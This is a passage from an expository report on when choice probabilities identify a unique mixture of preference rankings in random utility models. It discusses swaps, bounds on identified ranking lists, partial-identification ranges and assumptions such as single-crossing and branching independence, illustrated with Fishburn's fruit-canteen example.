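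Statistical software still reports a single logit estimate because it searches only among logit models, and only one of these fits. The other mixtures that fit are not logit models. In logit, the odds of choosing a over b equal the ratio of their scores, so the choice probabilities determine all the scores once we fix one of them. With four options, this leaves three free scores to fit 17 free probabilities. Caradonna and Turansick make the same point about probit and other models that add independent random terms with a known distribution to a score for each option. In these models, the choice probabilities between each option and one reference option determine all the scores.

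Logit gives a unique answer because it fills in the missing numbers with an assumption. We can think of a ranking in a logit mixture as a series of Luce choices, with the best option chosen from the full set, the second best from what remains, and so on. The probability of the ranking a, b, c, d is therefore the probability of ranking a first and b second, times the probability of choosing c over d. Among people with the same two favourites, the order of the favourites is independent of the order of the other two. This independence determines the entries in each of the six tables, but choices from menus of these four options cannot test it.

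Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen explain in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that Luce needed a separate assumption, his Ranking Postulate, to get from his Choice Axiom to this distribution over rankings. Statisticians call the distribution Plackett–Luce.

In *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, Yellott (1980) proved that if choice experiments with n options can't distinguish two general versions of Thurstone's model, experiments in which people rank all n options can't distinguish them either. A researcher who compares logit only with other models of this kind could therefore mistakenly think that choices reveal everything about rankings.

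### From one mixture to another by swaps

In Fishburn's example, if we cut each of the north canteen's rankings in the middle and exchange the lower halves, we get the south canteen's rankings. Caradonna and Turansick generalize this exchange to an operation called a swap. A swap takes a separable pair of rankings, exchanges the parts below the top group, and moves the same amount of weight from each of the two old rankings to the two new ones. The new rankings use the same arrows as the old ones, so no choice probability changes. They prove that two mixtures produce the same choices on every menu if and only if a finite sequence of swaps turns one into the other.

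A single swap is not always enough. The first and last columns of this table show two populations that produce the same choices, each divided equally among three rankings of six options:

| Start | After one swap | After two swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, e, f, c, d | a, b, c, d, f, e | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| b, a, c, d, f, e | b, a, e, f, c, d | b, a, e, f, c, d |
| c, d, b, a, e, f | c, d, b, a, e, f | c, d, b, a, f, e |

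The table also shows how the proof works. The aim is to build the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f from the rankings in the first column:

1. The ranking a, b, e, f, c, d already agrees with the target on its first two options. The target has c next.
2. Both populations have the same flow on every arrow, so some ranking in the first column must also put c directly below {a, b}. It is b, a, c, d, f, e. Exchanging the lower parts of these two rankings gives a, b, c, d, f, e, which agrees with the target on four options.
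3. The target now has e next, and c, d, b, a, e, f puts e directly below {a, b, c, d}. Another exchange completes the target.

Caradonna and Turansick call this "zippering" because each swap closes more of the gap between a ranking and its target. When the weights are unequal, each step moves no more weight than the target still needs and the rankings can supply. Once a target has all its weight, the remaining parts of the two mixtures still have matching flows, so the process can continue with the next target.

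The operation is called a Ryser swap after Ryser, who proved in 1957 that any two tables of zeros and ones with the same row and column totals can be turned into each other by exchanging zeros and ones at the corners of rectangles. A set of rankings can be written as such a table, but an arbitrary exchange may produce a column that corresponds to no ranking. A Ryser swap, which exchanges the lower parts of two rankings, always produces rankings.

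The theorem is most useful when a researcher has ruled out some rankings in advance. Suppose that the only permitted rankings are the six in the first and last columns of the table. Any one swap then leads to a ranking outside the list, such as a, b, c, d, f, e. The mixture is still not unique, because the two populations in the table both satisfy the restriction and produce the same choices. A sequence of swaps can turn one population into the other by passing through rankings outside the list. Checking uniqueness under a restriction therefore means considering whole sequences of swaps. In *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (2026), Caradonna and Turansick extend the approach to people who do not follow rankings and to choices made over time.

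### How many rankings an identified model can allow

To recover the weights, one could assume that people hold only certain rankings. *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2024) shows that if choice probabilities are always to determine the weights, the list of permitted rankings can contain at most (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 2 rankings, where n is the number of alternatives. This is one more than the number of free probabilities, because the weights on m rankings have only m − 1 free values.

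The proof uses a list of zeros and ones to describe what each ranking chooses. The weights are always unique exactly when no permitted ranking's list is a linear combination of the others. To count how many lists can be independent in this sense, we can add an arrow to the flow diagram from the empty set back to the full set, which turns each ranking into a closed loop. By a standard result in graph theory, the number of independent loops is the number of arrows minus the number of sets plus one. For four options this is 33 − 16 + 1 = 18.

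| Options | Rankings | Most that an identified model can allow | Share of all rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 42% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4,098 | 0.1% |

Chambers and Turansick also show how to build a list that reaches the limit for any number of options. With four options, removing one ranking from each of the six groups of four is enough, because the missing ranking fixes the free number in that group's table.

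Even when the number of rankings is below the limit, the mixture may not be unique, as in Fishburn's example, which needs only four rankings. Mild restrictions on the rankings also often leave too many for the model to be identified. For example, with five options, assuming that no two people have exactly opposite rankings still allows 60 rankings, but an identified model can have at most 50.

Chambers and Turansick conclude that such restrictions "must assume away almost all types of behavior". In practice, 4,098 rankings of ten options may be more than enough to describe a population, and few samples could estimate so many weights accurately. Choosing the right rankings is harder. If a restricted list fits the data, a mixture that includes some of the excluded rankings may fit equally well, so a good fit does not show that nobody holds the excluded rankings.

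The limit applies only to models that restrict which rankings people can hold. Logit allows every ranking but restricts their weights. With ten options, nine free scores determine the weights of all 3,628,800 rankings.

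## What can be known without a unique mixture

Many mixtures may fit the data and still give the same answer to a particular question. Every mixture that fits the choices in the north and south canteens has half of the customers preferring apples to bananas, even though those choices don't reveal how many prefer both apples to bananas and cherries to dates. The econometrician Charles Manski made a general method of reporting the whole range of answers the data allow, instead of adding assumptions until only one is left. Economists call this partial identification.

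### The polytope of fitting mixtures

If two mixtures fit the data, any blend of them fits too, because it produces the same choice probabilities. The fitting mixtures therefore form a convex set. Finitely many linear equations and inequalities define this set, so it is a polytope. Each point in it is a list of weights, unlike in the polytope from the section on the McFadden–Richter axiom, where each point is a list of choice probabilities.

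In Fishburn's example the polytope is a line segment, with the north canteen at one end and the south canteen at the other. Caradonna and Turansick prove that a fitting mixture is a corner exactly when no other mixture of the same rankings fits. The mixture with t = 0.25 isn't a corner, because it uses all four rankings and the north canteen's mixture, which uses two of them, also fits.

Suppose we want to know what share of people hold a ranking in some set S. The lowest and highest possible values are the solutions of two linear programs:

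minimize or maximize Σ ν(π), summed over the rankings π in S,

subject to

- Σ ν(π) = P_A(x), summed over the rankings π that put x first in A, for every observed menu A and every option x in it
- ν(π) ≥ 0 for every ranking π.

Blending the two solutions gives every value in between, so the range has no gaps.

For the share that prefers both a to b and c to d in Fishburn's example, S contains six rankings. The constraints give five of them zero weight, and the sixth, the ranking a, b, c, d, has weight t. The minimum is therefore 0, at the south canteen, and the maximum is 1/2, at the north canteen. If S instead contains the rankings with apples in second place, the minimum and maximum are both 1/2. Only two of these rankings can have positive weight, b, a, c, d and b, a, d, c, and their weights, 1/2 − t and t, add up to 1/2 for every t.

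According to Scheid, Wan and colleagues (*Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, 2026), the data always determine a share if and only if, for every mixture, it equals a constant plus fixed multiples of the observed choice probabilities. The share of customers who rank apples second meets this condition, since we can find it by removing each of the other fruits from the full menu in turn and adding up the customers that apples gain. If a share fails the condition and every ranking has positive weight, the range contains more than one value, because some change in the weights, small enough to keep them all positive, alters the share without altering any choice probability.

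Observing more menus can narrow the range. Suppose that all 24 rankings of the four fruits are equally common, but we see only choices from pairs, which all split evenly. These choices are consistent with any share from 0 to 1/2 of customers preferring both a to b and c to d. The share would be 1/2 if half the customers had the ranking a, b, c, d and half the reverse, and 0 if half had a, b, d, c and half the reverse.

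If we observe choices from every menu, the range shrinks to between 1/6 and 1/3. A sixth of the customers have apples and cherries as their two favourites, so they must hold both preferences. Another sixth have apples and bananas as their two favourites, and another sixth have cherries and dates. In each of these two groups, anywhere from none to half may hold both preferences, and no customers outside the three groups do.

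### Preferences between whole menus

Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, use these programs to bound the shares of preference orderings. They had in mind products whose appeal is hard to measure, such as television shows. A researcher would struggle to list the attributes that distinguish *Seinfeld* from *Friends*, but can treat them as separate options and study how people rank them. The paper is theoretical and analyses no data. It assumes that the observer knows one population's choice shares on many menus, as when different shows compete in each time slot, but cannot follow individual viewers from one menu to another.

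The programs can bound the share of people with one particular ranking, or the share who put a few chosen options in a given order. For some questions the range is a single value. Complete data determine the share of people who rank each option in each place. Sher and colleagues show that such data also determine people's preferences between any two or three menus, where a person prefers menu A to menu B if their favourite in A is better than their favourite in B.

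For two menus, we look at what people choose when both are available together. Those who choose something that is in A but not in B prefer A, and those who choose something in both menus are indifferent. With three menus, the share that prefers A to B and B to C is

P_B∪C(B∖C) − P_A∪B∪C(B∖C).

The first term is the share of people who prefer B to C. Subtracting the second removes those who still choose from B∖C when A is added, and who therefore don't prefer A to B. In Fishburn's example, let A contain apples and dates, B only bananas, and C only cherries. Everyone chooses bananas over cherries, and half choose bananas from the full menu, so 1 − 0.5 = 50% of the customers rank the menus in the order A, B, C.

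This is useful for judging a change in what a shop or a town offers, because it gives the share of people who would be better off. It does not extend to four menus. If each menu contains a single option, ranking the menus is the same as ranking four options, as in Fishburn's example. Sher and colleagues conjecture that choices involving further options would not solve this in general. The conjecture is easy to prove, because if everyone ranks the further options last and in the same order, adding them to a menu never changes a choice.

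Assuming that everyone prefers more of each good attribute rules out many rankings, but not enough to make the mixture unique. Suppose phones have scores from 1 to 4 for camera and battery life, and nobody prefers a phone that is worse on one score and no better on the other. Among four phones with scores of (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), each phone is better than any other on one attribute and worse on the other, so people may rank the four in any order. If everyone agrees about all the other phones, choices involving those phones add no information about how people rank these four.

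The same argument works whenever there are four options, none of which is at least as good as another on every attribute. Four such options exist with three attributes at three levels each, or with four attributes at two levels each. The assumption can still narrow a range, since the excluded rankings have zero weight in the program, but it does not generally reduce the range to one value.

### Choices from unobserved menus

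The same programs can predict choices from a menu for which we have no data. Suppose we know that in the first canteen, with the full menu, 50% of customers take apples, 30% bananas and 20% cherries. Without bananas on the menu, the customers who take apples or cherries would not change their choice. Those who take bananas could switch to either fruit, so between 50% and 80% of customers would take apples. The true figure in that canteen was 50%, the bottom of the range.

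Manski derived such bounds for finite sets of options in 2007. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, extend them to household budgets. They add the new budget to the observed ones, divide all the budgets into patches again, and list the rational choice types for the enlarged set. The program then fixes the shares on the observed patches and minimizes or maximizes a share on the new budget.

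Suppose that, among households with 12 pounds to spend on bread and milk, 20% buy mostly milk when milk costs twice as much as bread, and another 20% buy mostly bread when bread costs twice as much as milk. If both cost 1.50 pounds, the first group must still buy mostly milk and the second mostly bread, or their choices would contradict each other. The other 60% could buy mostly either one, so the share of households that buys mostly bread is between 20% and 80%.

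The range for average purchases is even wider, because the model does not restrict where on a patch households choose. Those who buy mostly bread could buy four to eight loaves, and the rest could buy zero to four. The average is therefore between 0.8 and 7.2 loaves.

For menus of separate options, the program can be much smaller. Any choice share is a sum of flows in the diagram from the section on Block–Marschak polynomials, so the unknowns can be the flows instead of the weights, as in Turansick's test. Flows are not enough to determine the share in Fishburn's example, which depends on how they split into paths.

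### Ranges from samples

With real data, the ends of the range are subject to sampling error. Suppose all customers in Fishburn's example still rank apples and bananas above cherries and dates, but a share p prefers apples to bananas and a share r prefers cherries to dates. The share with both preferences is at least the larger of 0 and p + r − 1, and at most the smaller of p and r. When p and r are both 1/2, the estimated upper end is the smaller of two noisy estimates, which is too low on average. The estimated lower end is too high on average, so the estimated range tends to be too narrow.

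Scheid and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an estimated end of the range is approximately normally distributed in large samples, which makes confidence intervals easy to compute. Their conditions exclude ties like this one. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) develops a method that allows for ties. For each candidate value, the method tests whether some mixture with that value comes close enough to the estimated shares, using a version of cone tightening adapted to the value. The confidence interval consists of the values that the test does not reject.

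They applied it to welfare rather than to unseen menus, but the program has the same form. As with bread and milk, a household is better off at 1977 prices if the goods it bought in 1976 would have cost less in 1977. The program adds up the weights of the choice types whose purchases reveal this, directly or through a chain of other years. The table shows results based on purchases by British households from 1975 to 1980 and by households in British Columbia from 1997 to 2002.

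| Households whose purchases reveal that they are better off | Estimated share | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, at 1976 prices than at 1977 prices | 15.0–15.5% | 13.0–18.3% |
| Britain, at 1977 prices than at 1976 prices | 80.3% | 78.4–83.1% |
| British Columbia, at 1999 prices than at 2002 prices | 29.9–34.1% | 27.2–38.5% |
| British Columbia, at 2002 prices than at 1999 prices | 62.4–70.1% | 59.4–72.8% |

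Some households' purchases do not reveal which prices were better for them. If we allow these households to have preferred either set of prices, between 15.0% and 19.7% of British households were better off at 1976 prices, before accounting for sampling error. This range is much narrower than the one for bread and milk, partly because the households actually faced both sets of prices.

If no mixture fits the estimated shares exactly, the programs have no solution. Deb and colleagues then use the mixtures that come closest. This is reasonable if the misfit is due to chance, but not if the test rejects the model. For that case, *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* proposes bounds that also allow choice types with intransitive preferences, and adding these types can only widen the range.

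All of this assumes that the people who face each menu are representative. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* derives bounds for cases where they aren't, provided that the observer knows how often people see each menu. In its example, half of a delivery platform's users see a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria, and 10% of them order sushi. The other half also see an expensive new sushi restaurant, and 90% of them order from the old sushi restaurant and none from the new one.

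The old sushi restaurant was far more popular among users who saw the new one because the platform mostly showed the new one to sushi lovers. Of all users, 5% chose the old restaurant from the short list and 45% chose it from the long list, so exactly half prefer it to the pizzeria. If everyone saw the long list, the 45% would choose it again, while the 5% might prefer the new restaurant. The old restaurant's share would therefore be between 45% and 50%, so adding the new restaurant can't have raised it.

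### The data that voting rules need

Many questions about what a group prefers don't depend on which fitting mixture is correct. If people vote according to their rankings, common voting rules need the following data:

- A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. Pairwise shares are therefore enough.
- Borda scores also need only pairwise shares. The traditional Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, so its average number of points is the sum of its pairwise shares.
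- Plurality voting elects the option that most people rank first, which is the most popular choice from the full menu.
- Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. After each elimination, the new first choices are the choice probabilities on the menu of surviving options. With ten options, this takes at most nine menus out of 1,013.

In the second canteen, 60% prefer apples to bananas and 70% prefer apples to cherries, so apples are the Condorcet winner. Their Borda score is the average of these shares, 0.65. Apples also win under plurality, with 50% of choices from the full menu. In an instant runoff, cherries are eliminated first with 20%, and apples then beat bananas by 60% to 40%.

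The data needed for one voting rule may not be enough for another. For example, when every pair splits evenly, pairwise shares don't determine how many people rank each option first. Choice shares from the full menu don't identify a Condorcet winner unless one option has a majority, because they don't show how people rank the options below their first choice.

It is harder to find the size of a bloc that agrees on several comparisons. If the comparisons involve only three options, choices from the set of three and from each pair are enough, since they determine the weights of all six rankings of the three. But if one comparison is between a and b and the other is between c and d, Fishburn's example shows that even complete data may not determine the bloc's size.

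### Choosing one mixture by convention

Someone who needs a single mixture can pick one from the polytope by a rule, such as choosing the sparsest mixture, the one with the fewest rankings. In Fishburn's example, this rule leaves a tie between the north and south canteens, which have two rankings each and imply opposite answers to the question about apples and cherries.

A single sparsest mixture, where one exists, is not evidence that people hold only a few rankings, because each corner of the polytope is a mixture of relatively few rankings whatever the population is like. With complete data on ten options, a corner has at most 4,098 rankings, even if the population holds all 3.6 million. Scheid and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole range, showing that each value in it can come from a mixture with at most one more ranking than this limit. A small number of rankings is therefore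 no reason to favour one answer over another.

Another rule is to choose the mixture with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as the data allow. In Fishburn's example, this is the mixture with t = 0.25, in which the two opinions are independent. This is a sensible guess if there is no reason to expect the opinions to go together, and because it is in the middle of the range, it can't be wrong by more than 0.25. But in the north canteen the true share is 0.5, and the estimate would still be 0.25 after a million more observations.

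Often nobody chooses a rule, and the mixture is whichever one an algorithm returns. When we split the flow in Fishburn's example into paths, starting with the ranking a, b, c, d gives the north canteen, and starting with a, b, d, c gives the south canteen. A program that tries rankings in alphabetical order would therefore always report the north canteen, even if the data came from the south canteen. Minimizing and maximizing the share of interest would reveal the problem, because the share would range from 0 to 1/2.

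## Assumptions that make the mixture unique

A researcher can assume something about people's preferences that only one of the fitting mixtures satisfies, instead of picking a mixture by convention. The north and south canteens from Fishburn's example are a good test of such assumptions. Their choice shares are consistent with any share of customers from zero to one half preferring both apples to bananas and cherries to dates, so an assumption that makes the mixture unique must imply a single share in this range.

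### Single-crossing rankings

Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017), in *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models*, start from options with a known order, such as insurance policies listed from the most cover to the least. They assume that people can also be ordered, from left to right, so that if one person prefers the earlier of two options, everyone further to the right does too. With insurance, the order might run from the least cautious person to the most cautious.

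The mixture is then unique because the share of people who prefer one option to another determines which people in the line they are. For example, if 30% of people prefer the earlier of two options, they must be the 30% at the right-hand end. Choices from pairs therefore reveal where in the line the preference between any two options changes, and these points together give everyone's ranking.

Suppose we apply this to Fishburn's canteens with the fruits in the order a, b, c, d. Half of the customers prefer apples to bananas, and half prefer cherries to dates. In each case they are the right half of the line. The right half must then have the ranking a, b, c, d and the left half b, a, d, c, which is the north canteen. If we list the fruits in the order a, b, d, c instead, the right half prefers apples to bananas and dates to cherries, and we get the south canteen. The choice shares are the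 same in both cases, so which canteen we get depends entirely on the order we chose. Insurance policies have a natural order, by amount of cover, but we have no comparable reason to list cherries before dates or after them.

The assumption rules out populations in which two opinions vary independently. It also rules out most rankings, and which ones it excludes depends on the data. Each new ranking along the line must reverse at least one pair of options, and no pair reverses twice. As Chambers and Turansick point out, a single-crossing mixture of rankings of n options therefore contains at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is 7 for four options and 46 for ten.

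We can often test the single-crossing assumption itself, though not the choice of order in Fishburn's example. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that choice probabilities fit a single-crossing mixture exactly when they satisfy regularity and a condition called Centrality. Centrality says that if options x, y and z come in that order and anyone chooses y from all three, then everyone who chose x must switch to y when x is removed, and everyone who chose z must switch to y when z is removed. The first canteen in this report, where the customers rank the fruits a, b, c or b, c, a or c, a, b, fails this test whatever the order. Customers switch from apples to bananas when apples run out, from bananas to cherries when bananas run out, and from cherries to apples when cherries run out, so one group always skips the fruit in the middle.

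### Edge-decomposable lists

Chambers and Turansick look more generally for lists of permitted rankings that always give a unique mixture. Their condition, edge decomposability, uses the flow diagram in which each ranking is a path. A list is edge decomposable if every selection of rankings from it includes one whose path has an arrow that no other path in the selection uses. We start with the whole list, where the flow on such an arrow equals the weight of its ranking. We subtract this weight along the ranking's path, remove the ranking from the list, and repeat with those that remain.

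For example, suppose the list contains only a, b, c, d and a, b, d, c and b, a, d, c. Only the last ranking starts with bananas, so its weight is the share of customers who choose bananas from the full menu. Only the first puts cherries above dates, so its weight is the share who choose cherries over dates. The second gets the remaining weight. In Fishburn's canteens, the first and last rankings each get 0.5 and the second gets 0, which is again the north canteen's mixture. We get this result only because we left b, a, c, d off the list. If we leave off a, b, c, d instead and allow the other three, we get the south canteen's mixture.

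Every list of rankings that a single-crossing mixture can use is edge decomposable. The list from the first canteen (a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b) is also edge decomposable, because each ranking has a different favourite, so each option's share on the full menu is the weight of the ranking that puts it first. Social choice theorists call this kind of list a Latin square and use it to produce cyclic majorities.

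A list can also give a unique mixture without being edge decomposable. Chambers and Turansick construct one with eight rankings of eight options, where each arrow in use belongs to two rankings. Among three of these rankings, each pair shares an arrow that carries the sum of the pair's weights. Adding two of these sums, subtracting the third and halving the result gives one of the weights, and the others follow.

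We can use edge decomposability to check a list of rankings that someone has proposed for other reasons. If no ranking on the list uses some arrow, we can also extend the list with any ranking that does. But edge decomposability gives no reason why people should hold the rankings on the list. The model is false if anyone holds a ranking that is not on it, and we can sometimes tell this from the data. For instance, if everyone in a canteen had the ranking b, a, c, d, no mixture of the three rankings in the example would fit.

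### Branching independence

*Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) describes how Elchin Suleymanov made the mixture unique without reducing what random utility can explain. He required the mixture to be branching independent, which means that among people who agree on which options make up their top k, the order of those k options is independent of the order of the rest. He proved that every rationalizable set of complete choice data has exactly one such mixture.

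To find a ranking's weight, we follow its path through the flow diagram and multiply the fractions of the flow that take each step. In Fishburn's example, half of the flow from the full set goes to {b, c, d}, all of that flow continues to {c, d}, and half of the flow from {c, d} goes to {d}. The ranking a, b, c, d therefore has a weight of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so do the other three rankings.

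With complete data, this is also the mixture with maximum entropy. The choice probabilities fix how the flow divides at each set. Letting a turn depend on earlier turns can only reduce its uncertainty, so total uncertainty is greatest when the turns are independent.

Branching independence is a substantive assumption, even though no choice data of this kind can contradict it. It is false in both of Fishburn's canteens, where a customer's preference between apples and bananas reveals their preference between cherries and dates.

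Branching independence can also give different answers about the same people when we add an option. Take the customers from an earlier section who have the rankings e, a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c, e, in equal numbers. With elderberries included, only one mixture fits, so it is the branching-independent one, and half of the customers prefer both apples to bananas and cherries to dates. If we remove elderberries and apply the same assumption, the answer is a quarter, even though nobody has changed their ranking of the other four fruits. This suggests that branching independence is better seen as a way to pick a representative mixture than as a description of people. Single-crossing does not have this problem, because people who are in line for five options are still in line when we ignore one.

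### Lotteries and prices

If the options have more structure, choices can reveal which opinions occur together. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that choices between lotteries identify the mixture if everyone maximizes expected utility. Such a person assigns a utility to each prize and values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

A lottery can combine two opinions that ordinary menus keep apart. Suppose each customer in Fishburn's canteens gives the four fruits utilities of 10, 8, 2 and 0, from best to worst. One lottery ticket gives apples with probability 0.51 and cherries with probability 0.49. Another gives bananas or dates with equal probability. The customers value the tickets as follows:

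| Canteen | Ranking | Apples or cherries | Bananas or dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | a, b, c, d | 6.08 | 4 |
| North | b, a, d, c | 4.08 | 6 |
| South | a, b, d, c | 5.1 | 5 |
| South | b, a, c, d | 5.06 | 5 |

Half of the customers in the north take the first ticket, but everyone in the south does. As with the lunch bags, each ticket in the south contains only one of a customer's two preferred fruits, so customers there choose the ticket with the slightly higher chance of a good fruit.

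*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* gives a short proof of the general result for money prizes. We can set the utility of the worst prize at 0 and that of the best at 1. With four prizes, each person then has two unknown utilities, u₁ and u₂, for the middle prizes. The share of people who choose a fixed lottery over a slightly different one is the share for whom r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ is below some threshold, and we can choose r₁, r₂ and the threshold by changing the second lottery. With enough lotteries, we learn the distribution of every weighted sum of u₁ and u₂. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, these distributions determine the joint distribution of u₁ and u₂, much as X-rays from every angle determine the shape of an object.

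Prices can play a similar role. Suppose each person buys at most one fruit, choosing the one whose value in money exceeds its price by the most, or nothing if no fruit is worth its price. When apples cost 50p and bananas cost 70p, the people who buy nothing are those who value apples below 50p and bananas below 70p. Measuring the share who buy nothing as both prices vary gives the joint distribution of the two values. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear, and Yang and Kopylov (2023) studied random utility with them. Quasi-linear preferences rule out any effect of wealth on the choice between goods, so if the prices of two cars both fell by 5,000 pounds, nobody would switch from the cheaper car to the more expensive one. This assumption is reasonable for fruit but less so for cars.

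### Relaxing expected utility

Expected utility can't account for the Allais paradox. People may, for example, prefer a certain prize to a gamble for a larger one, but prefer the gamble when the chances of winning each prize are cut in the same proportion. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, asks whether the mixture is still unique if we include preferences that allow this reversal.

With three prizes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle. An expected-utility maximizer's indifference curves, which connect equally good lotteries, are parallel straight lines. Betweenness preferences are a more general class whose indifference curves are straight but need not be parallel. In Lin's first example, a population consists of two equal groups whose indifference curves share only the line through the middle prize. If the groups swap all their lines below that one, we get two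 new kinds of people, but the choice probabilities on every menu stay the same. As in Fishburn's example, the lower parts of two preferences have changed places.

Lin's second example is more troubling for anyone who uses the expected-utility result. Each person's indifference lines all meet at a point outside the triangle. These points are spread evenly around a circle, and of the people who share a point, half prefer lotteries further clockwise and half prefer lotteries further counterclockwise. The probability of choosing lottery p from a menu of p, q and r is then ½(1 − α/180), where α is the angle at p, in degrees, between the directions to q and r. Expected-utility maximizers, whose indifference lines are parallel, would choose with the same probabilities if their lines faced every direction equally often. A population can therefore fit random expected utility perfectly, and the theorem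 would give a unique mixture of expected-utility preferences for it, even though nobody in it maximizes expected utility.

Lin's July 2026 paper, *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, examines how far preferences can depart from expected utility before the mixture stops being unique. It assumes that prizes are money and that people always prefer a higher chance of a better prize.

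| Preferences | Three prizes | Four or more prizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | Unique | Unique |
| Disappointment aversion | Unique | Unique |
| Weighted expected utility | Unique | Not always unique |
| Betweenness | Not always unique | Not always unique |

Disappointment aversion adds one number β to expected utility. When a prize is better than the lottery as a whole, the person divides the difference by 1 + β, so a positive β makes that difference count for less. In weighted expected utility, each prize also has a weight that multiplies its probability. With three prizes, each person has two unknown numbers, and choices reveal the distribution of every weighted average of the two, which is enough to recover their joint distribution. With four prizes, each person has four unknown numbers, and choices don't reveal the distributions of all the combinations that the proof requires.

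So a model with only a few parameters per person may still not be identified. Conversely, Jay Lu proved in 2021 that the mixture is unique for a model of ambiguity aversion in which each person has a set of beliefs, which no finite list of numbers can describe. Lin leaves open what the identified models have in common.

### Groups with their own scores

Statisticians often assume that a population consists of a few groups, each with its own scores for the options. Within a group, people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model or, for full rankings, the Plackett–Luce model. The population can then violate independence from irrelevant alternatives even though each group satisfies it. For example, one group may almost always take the train, while another almost always takes a bus of either color.

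The aim is to recover the scores and sizes of the groups. Even if everyone reports a full ranking, this may be impossible. Full rankings show the mixture of rankings directly, but there may be several ways to divide it into groups. Consider two populations that rank apples, bananas and cherries, where each group's scores add up to 1:

| Population | Size of group | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
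| First | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 5/7 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Second | 2/7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In both populations, apples come first for 35% of people, second for 30% and last for 35%, and bananas and cherries are equally likely to take either remaining place. Each of the six rankings is therefore as common in one population as in the other, but the two populations are made up of different groups.

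*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that such examples exist for k groups whenever there are at most 2k − 1 options. The proof also uses groups that differ only in their score for one option. The probability of a ranking then depends only on that option's place, so there are too few distinct probabilities to distinguish the groups. With two groups and at least four options, the scores and sizes are always unique.

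For more groups, the positive results are weaker. A model is generically identifiable if the parameter values for which uniqueness fails have measure zero, like a line drawn on a square. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution then have zero probability of being among them. Zhao and colleagues show that with m ≥ 6 options, a mixture of k groups is generically identifiable from full rankings if k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten options, this allows up to 24 groups, although uniqueness still fails for some parameter values when there are six or more groups.

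These results matter for studies that interpret the groups. In 2008, Gormley and Murphy fitted four groups to rankings of five options from an Irish election and described the groups as voting blocs. The negative theorem applies to four groups when there are fewer than eight options, and the generic result doesn't cover five options. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit equally well.

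Choices from pairs contain less information than full rankings, because the observer doesn't know which comparisons come from the same group. For two Bradley–Terry groups and n options, there are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 free scores in each group and the size of one group. Four options have seven unknowns but only six pairs, while five options have nine unknowns and ten pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, 2022) prove that five options are enough for generic identifiability. They used computer algebra to check that, for one set of scores, the equations have only one solution, apart from swapping the names of the groups. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends this to almost all scores.

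| Data | Groups | Options | Are the groups identified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full rankings | 2 | 3 | No |
| Full rankings | 2 | 4 or more | Yes |
| Full rankings | up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! | m, at least 6 | Generically |
| Choices from every set of three | 2 | 4 or more | Generically |
| Choices from every pair | 2 | 5 or more | Generically |

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two-group result for pairs filled a long-standing gap, but that many other cases are still open.

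An evenly divided population is one of the exceptions, though Zhang and colleagues call them "pathological special cases". Suppose two groups are the same size and have opposite preferences, so that if one group prefers apples to bananas with probability 0.9, the other does so with probability 0.1. The population as a whole then splits evenly on every pair. It would also split evenly if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, or if the groups disagreed about different fruits, so pairwise choices reveal nothing about what the groups disagree on or how strongly.

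The groups are also hard to estimate in populations close to the exceptions. If the first group has 51% of the people instead of half, the overall share preferring apples to bananas is 0.508. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the standard error is about 0.016, twice the 0.008 difference from an even split. The groups are probably identified in theory, but a sample of this size would provide little information about them.

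### A sharp answer or a range

Turansick argues against imposing assumptions to make the mixture unique, because they often have implausible consequences for behaviour. His main example is the Luce model, which is identified but has the red bus/blue bus problem. He also cites evidence that models of this family overestimate demand for expensive goods and give misleading estimates of how a price change for one product affects sales of another. He prefers to leave the model unrestricted and ask which data sets are consistent with only one mixture.

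The argument for restrictions is that many decisions need a number. A canteen packing lunch bags has to decide how many should contain both apples and cherries, and a range from none to half is little help. But a unique mixture gives the right answer only if the assumption is correct, and in Fishburn's example the possible assumptions cover the whole range:

| Assumption | Share preferring both apples to bananas and cherries to dates |
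| --- | --- |
| None | 0 to 0.5 |
| Single-crossing in the order a, b, c, d | 0.5 |
| Single-crossing in the order a, b, d, c | 0 |
| Branching independence | 0.25 |

It therefore makes sense to report the range as well, and to use a single number only when something outside the choice data, such as an obvious order of the options, supports the assumption.

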